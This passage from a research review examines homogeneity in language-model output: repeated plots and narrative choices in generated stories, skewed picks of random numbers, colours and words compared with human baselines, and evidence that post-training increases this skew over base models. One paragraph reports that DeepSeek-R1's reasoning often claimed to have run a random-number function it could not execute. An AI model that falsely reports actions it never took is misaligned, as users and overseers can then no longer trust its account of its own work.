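A more basic problem with the human comparison is that Xu and colleagues compared the human stories with continuations written by models, not with other human stories. Their result shows that models rarely produce what a person wrote, but not how often people repeat one another. Twenty people continuing Kafka's opening might also send the man to the second left fairly often. This limitation doesn't affect the finding that the models repeat themselves and each other.

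Thennal and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compare human stories with each other. They took 44 prompts from one Reddit forum and, for each prompt, two stories that different users posted within 15 minutes of each other, which left little time for copying. Ten models each wrote two stories per prompt. For each comparison, the researchers took one story as a reference and tested which of two others had the closer narrative. GPT-5 first reduced every story to its themes, actions and outcomes, and another program compared these summaries. The program's choices matched those of human annotators in 82% of a sample of 100 comparisons.

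When only one candidate came from the same model as the reference, the program usually chose it. For most of the larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, it did so between 80% and 90% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if origin made no difference. When a person wrote the reference, the program chose the other human story only 30.8% of the time, so a human story usually had more in common with a model's story than with another person's story from the same prompt. The human annotators' judgements followed the same pattern 73% of the time, but only 11 of the 100 comparisons were of this type.

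A rate below 50% suggests that human stories resemble model stories more than they resemble each other. This could be because models write something close to the average human story. If human stories were points scattered widely around a centre, with the model stories clustered near the middle, a point on the edge would usually be closer to the middle than to another point on the edge. When Thennal and Hatzel included only people and four large models, the human rate fell to 6.8%. Among people and three small OLMo models it was 50%, which suggests that the small models wrote stories unlike the human average but still similar to one another. These last two figures include only the decisions in which GPT-5, the judge, was most confident.

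### Narrative choices in longer stories

The stories from Reddit are a few hundred words long, which leaves little room for subplots or changes in the order of events. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied stories of about 5,000 words. Its 10,272 human short stories came from Books3, a collection of pirated ebooks. Gemini 2.5 Flash inferred a writing prompt from each story, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 wrote new stories from those prompts. Including the originals, there were 61,608 stories.

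To compare the human and model stories, Russell and colleagues developed 304 questions with fixed answers, such as how often a story jumps in time or whether the protagonist's choice resolves the plot. They derived the questions by having GPT-5.1 compare 600 stories and describe how the human and model versions differed. Gemini 3 Flash then answered every question for every story. It was also one of the five models under study, though its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240. The table gives some of the largest differences.

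| Narrative choice | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| Narrator explains the theme | 52% | 77% |
| Protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Ends in understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Emotion mainly shown through the body | 38% | 81% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |
| Reference to a specific text or author | 47% | 24% |

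These are differences of degree. Most human stories have no subplots either, and in over half of them the narrator explains the theme. The questions came from a search for features that distinguish human stories from generated ones, so the table exaggerates the overall difference between them. The prompts may also account for some of the gap, because the models never saw the original stories, and a prompt that condenses a 5,000-word story to its premise will usually drop the subplots and literary references.

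The differences are nevertheless regular enough to identify model stories. A classifier that used only narrative features, not style, separated human from model stories with a macro-F1 score of 93.2% (a measure that weights both groups equally). When Russell and colleagues had clichés and overwrought phrases edited out of 278 Gemini stories, the score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%, so the repetition is not limited to wording.

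In the same data, the models are closer to one another than to the human authors. Russell and colleagues represented each story by its answers and calculated an average position for each source. The average distance between two models was 4.3, compared with 6.6 between a model and the human authors. Even the two models furthest apart were slightly closer to each other than the human authors were to the nearest model. Human stories also varied more, with an average distance of 33.2 from their own centre, against 27.4 for the models. Both of these distances are much larger than those between the averages, so the models share tendencies without all writing the same story.

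Russell and colleagues also ranked stories by how far they lay from their nearest neighbours. The human version was the most isolated of the six for 57.8% of prompts, compared with 16.7% expected by chance. This is weaker evidence than the distances from each group's own centre, because the collection contains five model stories for every human one. Model stories therefore have more potential neighbours of the same kind, which makes them look less isolated.

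The models also have habits of their own. Given six possible sources, the classifier scored 68.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing, and it most often confused one model with another. Events escalated less in Claude's stories than in those from any other source. Gossip drove the plot in 64% of GPT's stories, compared with 44% to 55% of those from other sources. These individual habits seem less settled than the shared ones. GPT's distinguishing habit is dream sequences in the abstract quoted in 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It's Stupid and Bad*, but gossip in another version.

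*How LLMs Build Fictional Worlds* (2026) compares 8,000 generated stories with human fiction and finds that the models use places more for atmosphere and less as locations for action. Russell and colleagues likewise found that models rely more on settings to reflect what a character feels. A lighthouse suits both uses, but neither study tested whether this is why models choose it.

### Repetition under detailed prompts

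Many people who ask chatbots for fiction supply a premise, characters or a setting, and Hamilton and Mimno's percentages don't apply to those requests. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) extracted 275,635 English story requests from WildChat, with a median length of 114 words. They had removed every prompt under 20 words, so the median overstates the typical length, and the data can't show how common bare requests are.

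A detailed prompt fixes some of the story elements that models otherwise tend to repeat, so a request for a comedy in a Korean restaurant will rarely produce a story set in a lighthouse. But repetition persists in whatever the prompt leaves open. The opening of a Kafka story fixes the street, the time of day and the two characters, yet half of GPT-4's continuations send the man down the second street on the left.

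*AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) describes 50 stories that OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini wrote in response to "Write a 1500 word potential American story". In most of them, the protagonist revives a small town by organising a festival or otherwise restoring pride in its heritage. Changing the country in the prompt to Norway added fjords, mountains and forest spirits but left the plot largely intact. The protagonist, often a girl who had recently come home from the city, usually saved the village by bringing the community together.

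A longer starting text doesn't necessarily make the stories more varied either. In *Creative Convergence or Imitation?* (2026), a study of genre fiction in Chinese, several popular Chinese models each continued the same novel openings five times. They tended towards the same three-part plot, in which a hero sets out, defeats an enemy and triumphs. StoryScope drew its prompts from more than 10,000 different stories, but the models it tested still favoured explicit themes and single plots.

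Rewording the instruction does little to make the stories more unusual. Xu and colleagues tried 20 versions of the instruction around the same story prompts, and the uniqueness scores varied with a standard deviation of only 1.1, while human stories scored more than 6 points higher than the models' stories. The premise matters more. Prompts that led people to write unusual stories tended to do the same for models, with a correlation of 0.48 for GPT-4 and 0.34 for LLaMA-3. A better premise can therefore produce a less predictable story, but part of the originality then comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

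Deshmukh and colleagues found a weaker effect in ordinary use. They scored how distinctive the vocabulary of each prompt and each story was compared with a pooled sample of the generated stories. The correlation between the two scores was 0.19, or 0.35 for only the first 100 words of each. In 600 cases where a user had revised a prompt at least three times in a row, the final story was only slightly more distinctive than the first. The models were older versions of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and o1-mini. Unusual vocabulary is also an imperfect guide to an unusual plot.

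Some kinds of detail in a prompt seem to produce more varied stories than others. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) adds a different author biography to each request for the first chapter of a literary novel. The average similarity between the texts fell from 0.682 to 0.580, on a scale where 1 means that the numerical representations of two texts' meanings point in the same direction. With biographies, the generated texts were on average more varied within a genre than the human ones. This result is compatible with StoryScope because the two measure different things. Biographies can lower similarity in meaning by spreading stories across many subjects and places, even if every story still explains its theme and ends in acceptance.

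Sedaghat Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, used the StoryScope data to ask how much of the similarity between models comes from the prompt itself. The method measures the distance D(same) between stories that two models wrote from one prompt, and the distance D(matched) between stories that they wrote from different prompts with similar content. The index is

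RCI = (D(matched) − D(same)) / D(matched)

Across 51,240 stories compared on 213 narrative features, the average index was 0.41, meaning that stories from the same prompt were 41% closer to each other than stories from similar prompts. The index ranged from 0.33 for the handling of time to 0.53 for point of view.

A high value on this index partly shows that the models follow their prompts, so it is not a simple measure of how much they converge. If every model told the same story regardless of the prompt, the two distances would be equal and the index would be zero. Two human writers given the same detailed prompt would presumably also score above zero. When Sedaghat Payam restricted the comparison to more closely matched prompts, the index fell to 0.35 and then to 0.25, with 690 prompts left at the strictest level reported in full. Some fall is inevitable, because the two distances must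 become equal as the prompts become identical. Sedaghat Payam therefore warns against treating the remaining value as a tendency independent of the prompt.

None of the detailed prompts in these data has more than one human story. Russell and colleagues have one original per prompt, and its author never saw the prompt. Thennal and Hatzel have two human stories per prompt, but their prompts are short Reddit premises. People writing from the same 100-word brief would also share characters, events and perhaps endings, so their stories are needed as a comparison to judge how much of the models' agreement on such a brief is excessive.

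## Random numbers, colours and other free choices

Psychologists were collecting people's free choices of numbers decades before language models existed, so these choices have a human baseline that story prompts lack. In *The predominance of seven and the apparent spontaneity of numerical choices*, Kubovy and Psotka (1976) asked 558 passers-by for the first number from 0 to 9 that came to mind. According to Ansari's summary, 28.4% of the 1,770 answers from this and three older studies were 7, compared with the 10% expected if every number were equally likely.

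### Why people say 7

Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people try to give an answer that looks spontaneous, so they discard any number with an obvious reason behind it. They conjectured that this rules out 0 and 1 as endpoints and perhaps 5 as the midpoint. It would also rule out the familiar series 2, 4, 6, 8 and 3, 6, 9, leaving only 7.

Their other results fit the conjecture better than they fit a simple liking for the digit. When asked for a number in the twenties, 27.7% of 166 people said 27, but only 15.5% of 139 people said 77 when asked for one in the seventies. Kubovy and Psotka thought 77 looked too trite. In two further experiments described in the newsletter The Ruffian, the share who said 7 fell to about 17% when the range ran from 6 to 15, and by the same amount when the researcher casually mentioned 7 as an example. These figures are still above 10%, so 7 may have some appeal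 of its own. *A short note on number preference* also argues that the cognitive explanation and a cultural one are compatible.

Nelson (2013), in *The Consistency of Random Numbers*, asked one group of people for a random number between 1 and 100 and another group for their favourite. The popularity of each number in one group correlated with its popularity in the other at 0.48. Favourites were smaller, averaging 30.7 compared with 46.9 for random numbers, and 7, 13, 42 and 69 stood out among them. Among the random numbers, 5, 67 and 69 tied for first place. Fewer than 600 people took part, so each number received about three answers per group on average, and a repeat of the survey could easily produce different leaders. Such small counts also lower a correlation, so the two groups' preferences may be more similar than 0.48 suggests.

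Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, cites a YouTube channel's survey in which 200,000 people chose a number from 1 to 100. Numbers containing a 7, including 7, 37, 73 and 77, were the most popular, and multiples of 10 were the least.

### The numbers that chat models return

Coronado-Blázquez made 75,600 calls to six models, each time asking for one random number and no other text. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and DeepSeek-R1 14B. Each model received 100 calls for every combination of seven languages, six temperatures and three ranges. The most frequent answers were 3 and 4 for the range 1 to 5, 5 and 7 for 1 to 10, and 37, 47 and 73 for 1 to 100.

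When asked for a number from 1 to 10, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 and Phi-4 returned 7 in about 80% of calls, nearly three times the share among Kubovy and Psotka's respondents. *You can’t ask an LLM to be “more random”*, by the consultancy Springboards, reports even higher figures from the firm's own test with English prompts. GPT-4o returned 7 in 92 out of 100 calls, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 90 and Gemini 2.0 Flash in all 100. For the range 1 to 50, the widely reported answer is 27. Ukrainska Pravda's *AI has a favorite number, and it's not 42* reports that ChatGPT, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 all gave that number.

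The language of the request can change which number a model favours and how often the model returns it. At a temperature of 2, Gemini 2.0 returned 7 in every English call but in only 54% of Spanish calls and 34% of Japanese ones. Llama 3.1 most often returned 8 in Chinese and Russian. In most cases, models rarely returned the lowest or highest number in the range, but Gemini 2.0 most often returned 1 when asked in Japanese for a number from 1 to 5.

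Temperature had less effect on most of the models, which kept returning the same few numbers. Coronado-Blázquez also calculated an index of randomness, and its highest value for the range 1 to 10 came from Mistral in Spanish at a temperature of 0.1. This is strange, because a low temperature makes a model's answers less varied. The likely reason is that the formula divides by the square root of the temperature, so the same answers score about 4.5 times higher at 0.1 than at 2.

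DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and much of this text appears aimed at producing a random choice. In over 60% of the reasoning texts, the model proposed a Python function that draws a random number, and it often wrote that it had run the function, although it could not run code. Other texts used imaginary dice rolls or the current time. A single reply could include as many as 40 candidates, and the final answer often differed from the number the reasoning had settled on. On the index, DeepSeek-R1's answers were at best slightly more random than those of Mistral, which answered without such reasoning.

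*The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently capable models can produce fairly random numbers by calling a tool or by working through the steps of a pseudo-random number generator. Such a generator computes each number from an internal state, which it then updates, so a model that emulates one must carry the state from one call to the next. Two new conversations that start from the same state would give the same number.

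### Computing the probability of every integer

One hundred calls are enough to show that a model favours 7 on a range of ten. On the range 1 to 100, they can't distinguish a number that the model returns once in 500 calls from one that it never returns. Ansari removed this limit by computing the probabilities for 18 lines of open-weight models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. The prompt requested a random integer between 1 and N, inclusive, with only the number in the reply, and N was 5, 10, 20, 30 or 100. The probability of an integer n is

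P(n) = Σ [P(v₁ | prompt) × P(v₂ | prompt, v₁) × …] × P(stop | prompt, v)

where v is a way of writing n as a sequence of tokens v₁, v₂ and so on, and the sum covers the different ways. Ansari included two for each integer, one with a space before the number and one without, because most tokenisers treat them as different tokens. The sum leaves out unusual spellings, such as 17 written as two separate digits by a model that has a single token for it. Each P(n) is therefore a lower bound.

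The final factor is the probability that the model stops after the number. Ansari counted starting a new line as stopping. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and starts with 1 with probability 0.60. After the 1, it writes 7 with probability 0.90 and stops with probability 0.01. Without the stop factor, the answers 1 and 17 would have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.54, which add up to more than 1 because every 17 also counts as a 1. With the stop factor, the answer 1 has a probability of 0.006, while 17 stays close to 0.54 if the model nearly always stops after the 7.

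The probabilities of the integers from 1 to N usually add up to less than 1, because the model might write a sentence instead. Ansari calls their total the valid mass and divides each P(n) by it before comparing the distribution with a uniform one. The check against sampled replies covered only Qwen3-0.6B at a temperature of 0.7. The valid mass was 0.150 by computation and 0.144 in the samples, so about one reply in seven was a bare integer. For the main results, Ansari used a temperature of 1 and excluded any combination of model and prompt format with a valid mass below 0.10.

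A base model may not follow an instruction, so it needs a different prompt from a tuned one. Ansari showed each base model two examples of a request and an answer, then a third request to complete. For the tuned models, Ansari started the reply with "Answer: ". Both kinds of model then had to produce a number at the same point, so a tuned model's tendency to open with "Sure" didn't affect the comparison.

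### Fifteen base models and their tuned versions

The table shows the total variation distance (TV) from a uniform distribution for the range 1 to 30, where the maximum is 0.967. The last two columns give the effective number of equally likely answers, calculated from Ansari's entropy figures. For a fair draw, this number is 30.

| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Effective answers, base | Effective answers, tuned |
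|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-4b | 0.135 | 0.966 | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| gemma-3-1b | 0.178 | 0.964 | 27.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.196 | 0.946 | 26.2 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.235 | 0.910 | 25.2 | 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.110 | 0.784 | 28.9 | 4.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 28.8 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 16.8 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.079 | 0.561 | 29.2 | 11.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 29.1 | 13.4 |
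| Qwen3-8B | 0.475 | 0.924 | 15.4 | 1.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.276 | 0.645 | 24.1 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.225 | 0.504 | 25.3 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.360 | 0.626 | 21.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.498 | 0.739 | 15.4 | 6.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 28.3 | 24.4 |

In all 15 pairs, the tuned version was less uniform than its base model. The largest change was in gemma-3-4b, whose tuned version gave 17 a probability of 0.9996. The results differed a lot between families. Six tuned models, all from Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen families, had fewer than two effective answers. The tuned Llama and OLMo models kept between 6 and 13, and SmolLM2 kept 24 of its original 28.

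If tuning had no consistent effect, the chance of all 15 pairs moving in the same direction would be about 6 in 100,000. This calculation treats the pairs as independent, but eight of them are Qwen models that share a developer and probably much of their training. Two other pairs, gemma-2-2b and Mistral-7B, failed the test for valid mass. Gemma-2-2b also became less uniform, and the tuned Mistral-7B almost never stopped after a bare number. The comparison covers all post-training together, so it can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of supervised fine-tuning.

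Concentration doesn't consistently increase as the range widens. The tuned models' median TV was 0.85 of the maximum possible for the range 1 to 5, 0.74 for 1 to 20 and 0.85 for 1 to 100. For base models, the share stayed between 0.20 and 0.24 at all five ranges.

### Endpoints, round numbers and odd numbers

Ansari also measured which kinds of number lose probability. The table gives medians across 16 base models and 33 tuned conditions, where a condition is one tuned model with one prompt format. A value of 1 means no avoidance or preference.

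| Measure | 1 to 20 | 1 to 30 | 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number 1 relative to the average interior number, base | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| Number 1 relative to the average interior number, tuned | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiples of 10 relative to a fair draw, base | 0.99 | 1.12 | 0.92 |
| Multiples of 10 relative to a fair draw, tuned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Odd relative to even, base | 1.09 | 1.01 | 1.16 |
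| Odd relative to even, tuned | 1.64 | 1.24 | 2.09 |

Base models already avoid the endpoints to some extent. Across the five ranges, they returned 1 and N 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the average number between them. The two examples in their prompt may contribute to this, since neither answer was an endpoint (4 from a range of 1 to 7, and 9 from a range of 1 to 12). Tuned models almost never returned either endpoint, even for the range 1 to 5, where endpoints are two of the five possible answers.

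Models avoid round numbers only after tuning. The multiples of 10 counted here exclude the top of the range, so the low figures for tuned models don't just repeat the result for endpoints. The result is firmer for the range 1 to 100, which has nine such multiples, than for 1 to 30, which has only two. Tuned models also chose other multiples of 5 less often than a fair draw would. In the range 1 to 100, they chose those numbers 16% as often as a fair draw would, and they almost never chose multiples of 10.

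Part of this avoidance follows from the concentration. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 17 almost never returns any other number, whether an endpoint such as 1 or 20 or an interior number such as 12. Ansari compared how often models returned the endpoints with the average for interior numbers, which in a collapsed model comes almost entirely from the favourite. Comparing the endpoints with the median interior number would better show how much the model avoids endpoints specifically. For round numbers, the different results for multiples of 10 and other multiples of 5 suggest that something besides concentration is involved.

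A model that avoids multiples of 10 will return more odd numbers for that reason alone, so Ansari removed the endpoints, every multiple of 5 and each model's favourite before comparing odd numbers with even ones. Without these controls, the ratio of odd to even numbers for the range 1 to 5 was 7.32, mostly because the usual favourite, 3, is odd. With them, 21 of the 33 tuned conditions favoured odd numbers for both 1 to 20 and 1 to 30, a split that could easily be chance. For 1 to 100, 27 of the 33 favoured odd numbers, as did all 16 base models, although the preference in the base models was slight.

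These habits match only part of Kubovy and Psotka's account of human choices. Tuned models avoid the endpoints and consistently favour odd numbers on the widest range, but they don't generally avoid the midpoint, which is their most common choice for the range 1 to 5. Ansari points out that the account doesn't include round-number avoidance, but a study based mainly on the digits 0 to 9 could hardly have detected it. The YouTube survey, in which multiples of 10 were the least popular choices, suggests that people also avoid round numbers.

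The data are not enough to show whether models favour prime numbers. Coronado-Blázquez describes the favourites as prime, which people tend to find more random, but they include 4 and 42, which are not prime. Ansari excluded multiples of 5 and the model's favourite, and found that tuned models favoured primes over other odd numbers. In the range 1 to 30, however, the only other odd numbers left were 9, 21 and 27, which are all multiples of 3, so a tendency to avoid multiples of 3 would produce the same result.

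### How far models agree on a number

Tuned models agree strongly on small ranges. The number 3 was the most probable answer from 1 to 5 in 30 of Ansari's 33 conditions, and 7 was the most probable from 1 to 10 in 28. Agreement was weaker on larger ranges, where the leading number was 14 from 1 to 20 (12 conditions), 17 from 1 to 30 (14 conditions) and 42 from 1 to 100 (13 conditions, followed by 73 in six). GPT-4o, which is not among these models, also answered 42 in 78% of calls on the 1 to 100 range. Coronado-Blázquez used the same range but did not find 42 among the most frequent answers, so the leading number depends partly on which models a study includes.

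The 33 conditions come from only 17 models, nearly all of them counted twice, once with the reply left open and once with "Answer: " supplied. Some of the agreement is therefore between two conditions of the same model.

Agreement on the wider ranges is weaker but still far above chance. Based on Ansari's counts, two conditions drawn at random have the same favourite about 72% of the time for 1 to 10 and about 18% for 1 to 100. If each condition's favourite were picked at random from the range, the figures would be 10% and 1%. For 1 to 100, no single number is the favourite in most conditions, yet agreement is about 18 times the chance rate, compared with about seven times for 1 to 10.

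Informal tests suggest that newer models follow the same pattern. In Mihalik's *Picking a Random Number*, every model returned 4 most often when asked for a number from 1 to 6, and at least one model from each developer returned only 4. An anonymous web page, *A number between 1 and 10,000*, describes a test in which about 50 models each gave one number. The answers included 2473 from DeepSeek V4 Flash, 3847 from DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4718 from GPT-5.5, none of which has a zero or a repeated digit. Neither test is detailed enough to be strong evidence.

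### Colours

Researchers have studied colour choices much less than number choices, and the best evidence comes from asking models to name a colour rather than pick one at random. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, sent 105 models the prompt "Name a color. Reply with one word only." eight times each, in separate conversations. Blue was the answer in 81% of replies, and in 77% without the one-word limit, so the limit had little effect.

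At least three in five of the models must have returned blue in most of their replies, because only 19% of the pooled replies named another colour. A model that returned blue in no more than half of its eight replies named another colour at least four times, so at most 38% of the models can have done so.

Blue is also a common answer among people. IFLScience describes a 1972 study in which 533 schoolchildren wrote down a number between 0 and 9 and the name of a colour. Seven and blue were by far the most common answers. Researchers found similar results in Kenya and Australia later in the 1970s. The task was close to Parikh's request, since the children were not told to choose at random.

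A search found no study that reports how often models choose each colour, either at random or as a favourite. Results for one kind of request may not apply to the other, since Nelson found that people's random numbers differed from their favourite numbers. A tuned model may also say it has no favourite colour when asked, so the wording of the request matters even more.

*Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* comes closest to a test of random colours. Its benchmark, RandomBench, asks models to choose at random among equivalent options in text or images, and the paper reports strong preferences for particular colours and numbers. Its main results combine many kinds of choice into one score, the entropy divided by its maximum, which is 1 when all options are chosen equally often and 0 when the model always gives the same answer. On English text,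 Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.11, GPT-5.1 0.60 and Kimi K2.5 0.78. Kimi's score fell to 0.18 in Chinese. Because scores vary so much between models and languages, it is risky to predict how a given model would pick a random colour from the fact that most models name blue.

### Other one-word choices

Colour is one of many categories in which a single answer dominates. Parikh tested 96 requests of this kind, and in 28 of them one answer made up at least 80% of replies. Oak made up 95% of answers for trees, hammer 95% for tools and rose 92% for flowers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58% of replies. Agreement was lowest for virtues, where honesty led with 23%.

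The request "Pick a word" specified no category, yet 46% of the 816 replies were "serendipity". The next most common word, "apple", made up about 5%. The replies contained only 122 different words.

These results cover much larger and newer models than Ansari's, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Small models don't account for the concentration. When Parikh counted only the 87 models from the major American, Chinese and enterprise developers, the share of "serendipity" rose slightly, to 49%. Among the other 18 models, which were mostly small or tuned to adopt a persona, the share was 28%.

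People also favour certain answers, but less strongly. Parikh compared the models' answers with published norms in which American students listed members of a category, and counted only each student's first answer. Across 20 categories, the share of the most common answer averaged 69% among models and 36% among people. For trees, oak's share was 95% among models and 31% among people. Models rarely give some answers that are common among people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 replies from models. The tasks differed, since each student wrote a list and each model gave one word.

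Each model gave eight replies, while each student contributed one first answer, so the models' results also mix repetition by a single model with agreement between models. For 14 of the categories, Parikh counted one vote per model, for its most frequent answer. The leading answer then had 75% of the models' votes, compared with 34% of the people's, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. The models therefore agree with one another far more than people do, even when repetition within each model is excluded. However, the two groups had the same leading answer in only 5 of the 14 categories, although 92% of the models' votes went to an answer that at least one person had given.

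The models' answers were generally more concentrated than the students', but not when they were asked to name a country. Among the students, 66% named their own country, the United States. The models named it twice in 820 replies and most often named Japan, France or Canada. A person's own country is an obvious first answer, so people of another nationality would presumably give a different one.

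Parikh compared individual models by calculating how surprising each one's answers were given the other models' answers. The score is the average of −log₂ p, where p is the share of the other models' replies that match the answer, with a small adjustment for answers that no other model gave. One extra point means an answer is half as common among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, equivalent to an answer that makes up half of the other models' replies. GPT-6 Astra scored 1.41. Phi-4 had the highest, 5.30, and 32% of its answers matched no other model's.

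A high score can have two causes. Some models, such as Phi-4, spread their probability more widely, and their answers move closer to the common ones at a temperature of 0. Others are just as repetitive as the rest but repeat a different answer. Claude Fable 5 returned gouda in all eight replies when asked for a cheese and mango in all eight when asked for a fruit, where most other models returned cheddar and apple.

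When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly give the same second choice. Mango made up 77% of the fruits other than apple, and mustard made up 91% of the condiments other than ketchup.

Reasoning doesn't make the answers more varied here either. Parikh tested 25 models that let users turn reasoning off. Their average score was 2.10 with reasoning off and 1.54 in the default setting, where 22 of the 25 gave more conventional answers.

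All of these favourites also depend on the exact wording. When the prompt was "Name a gemstone", diamond made up 30% of the replies, sapphire 27% and ruby 21%. When Parikh asked a subset of 44 models for "a precious stone", the phrase used in the human norms, diamond made up 88%.

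## Whether base models show the same skew, and at which training stage it grows

Base models lean slightly towards some of the same answers as chat models, but post-training adds most of the skew. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and preference tuning can each add to it, and how much each adds varies by model family. In Ansari's 15 pairs of base and tuned models, every tuned model's answers were less uniform than its base's. These pairs compare only the start and end of post-training, so researchers need models saved partway through to find which stage is responsible.

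### Llama's base model also favours 7

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. They compared the base model with Meta's chat model and with three models from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. They tested all five at 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

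The base model's most common answer was 7, but it dominated far less than in the tuned models. Meta's chat model returned 7 most of the time. By a chi-squared measure, the tuned models were roughly ten or more times as far from uniform as the base model. The tuned model closest to uniform had been through SFT alone. All the 70B models, including the base model, were further from uniform than the 8B ones.

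West and Potts also had the models play two games in which a predictable player loses. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent was a program that had access to the model's probabilities and played whatever beat the model's most likely move. In hide-and-seek, the model chose one of seven places to hide, and the program searched the most likely one. The table shows the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

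| Player | Rock-paper-scissors, 8B | Rock-paper-scissors, 70B | Hide-and-seek, 8B | Hide-and-seek, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even random choice | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Base | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Tulu after SFT | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Meta's chat model | −36.9 | −50.1 | −13.0 | −38.0 |

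The base models did worse than choosing uniformly at random in both games, so they were already skewed. In rock-paper-scissors, their most likely move usually had a probability of around a half instead of a third. At both model sizes, SFT reduced performance most in hide-and-seek, and DPO reduced it most in rock-paper-scissors.

When West and Potts asked for ten random integers in one reply, the overall frequencies became more even, partly because the tuned models avoided repeating a number. Ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, and only about one sequence in 650 has none. The base models most often produced three repeats, while the tuned models most often produced none. An even spread within one reply is poor evidence that a model is choosing at random.

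In an earlier comparison, *Creativity Has Left the Chat*, Mohammadi (2024) had the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B invent 100 customers one at a time, each with a name, age, nationality and personality type. The chat version repeated itself more than the base version. Mohammadi attributes this to RLHF, but the chat version had also been through SFT, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

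### Base and tuned models given the same target

Jang and colleagues ran the broadest set of tests. GPT-4o favoured 42, 7 and heads, and it returned G in 47% of calls for a random letter. Its random decimals between 0 and 1 all fell between 0.27 and 0.76. The favourite number from 1 to 100 varied between chat models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 47 in all 200 calls, Gemini 3 Flash returned 42 in 91% of calls, and Llama-3.3-70B returned 53 in 89%. DeepSeek V3.2 most often returned 1 (33%), an endpoint that Ansari's tuned models almost never returned. GPT-5.4's answers were much less concentrated, and its favourite, 73, made up only 11% of them.

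These tests had no matched base models, so Jang and colleagues tested three open model families with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a target distribution and asked for one draw from it. The five targets were an even choice from 1 to 5, a fair coin, a 70/30 split and two uneven distributions over five options. They did not ask the base models for a number from 1 to 100, so their results don't show whether those models favour 42. The table gives the average total variation distance (TV) from the five targets, with 200 calls for each.

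| Model | Base | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

A program that ignored the stated probabilities and gave every option an equal chance would have an average TV of 0.18, or about 0.20 with the sampling error from 200 calls. A program that always returned the most likely option would average 0.54. The base models therefore did about as well as choosing with equal chances, and the tuned Qwen model did about as well as always returning the most likely option.

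The base models weren't simply choosing evenly, however. On the 70/30 split, Mistral's base model had a TV of 0.03 and Qwen's had 0.08, compared with 0.20 for an even choice. They did worse on the two uneven five-way targets, where their TVs were close to those of an even choice. Jang and colleagues count these results as failures, but it's impossible to tell from the distances alone whether the base models concentrated their answers too much or spread them too widely.

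The even choice from 1 to 5 is a clearer test of skew. Over 200 calls, a fair generator would show a total variation distance of about 0.06. The base models ranged from 0.11 to 0.18, a slight preference for some numbers, and the tuned models ranged from 0.40 to 0.80, the maximum. Tuning increased the distance in 14 of the 15 comparisons between a base model and its tuned version. The exception was Llama on the 70/30 split, where the distance fell from 0.15 to 0.02.

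The base and tuned models received different prompts, which could explain part of the gap. Jang and colleagues, like Ansari, gave the base models examples first, using three questions with answers. The tuned models received only the question, in their usual chat format. Examples with different answers may encourage a base model to vary its own. West and Potts gave every model the same basic instruction without examples, so their result for 7 does not depend on examples. However, a base model that misunderstood the request could still give scattered answers and appear more random than it is.

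### Scaling the effect of training up and down

Jang and colleagues dealt with the prompt problem by changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Subtracting the base model's weights from the tuned model's gives the update that post-training made. They then added a fraction α of this update to the base model:

weights(α) = base weights + α × (tuned weights − base weights)

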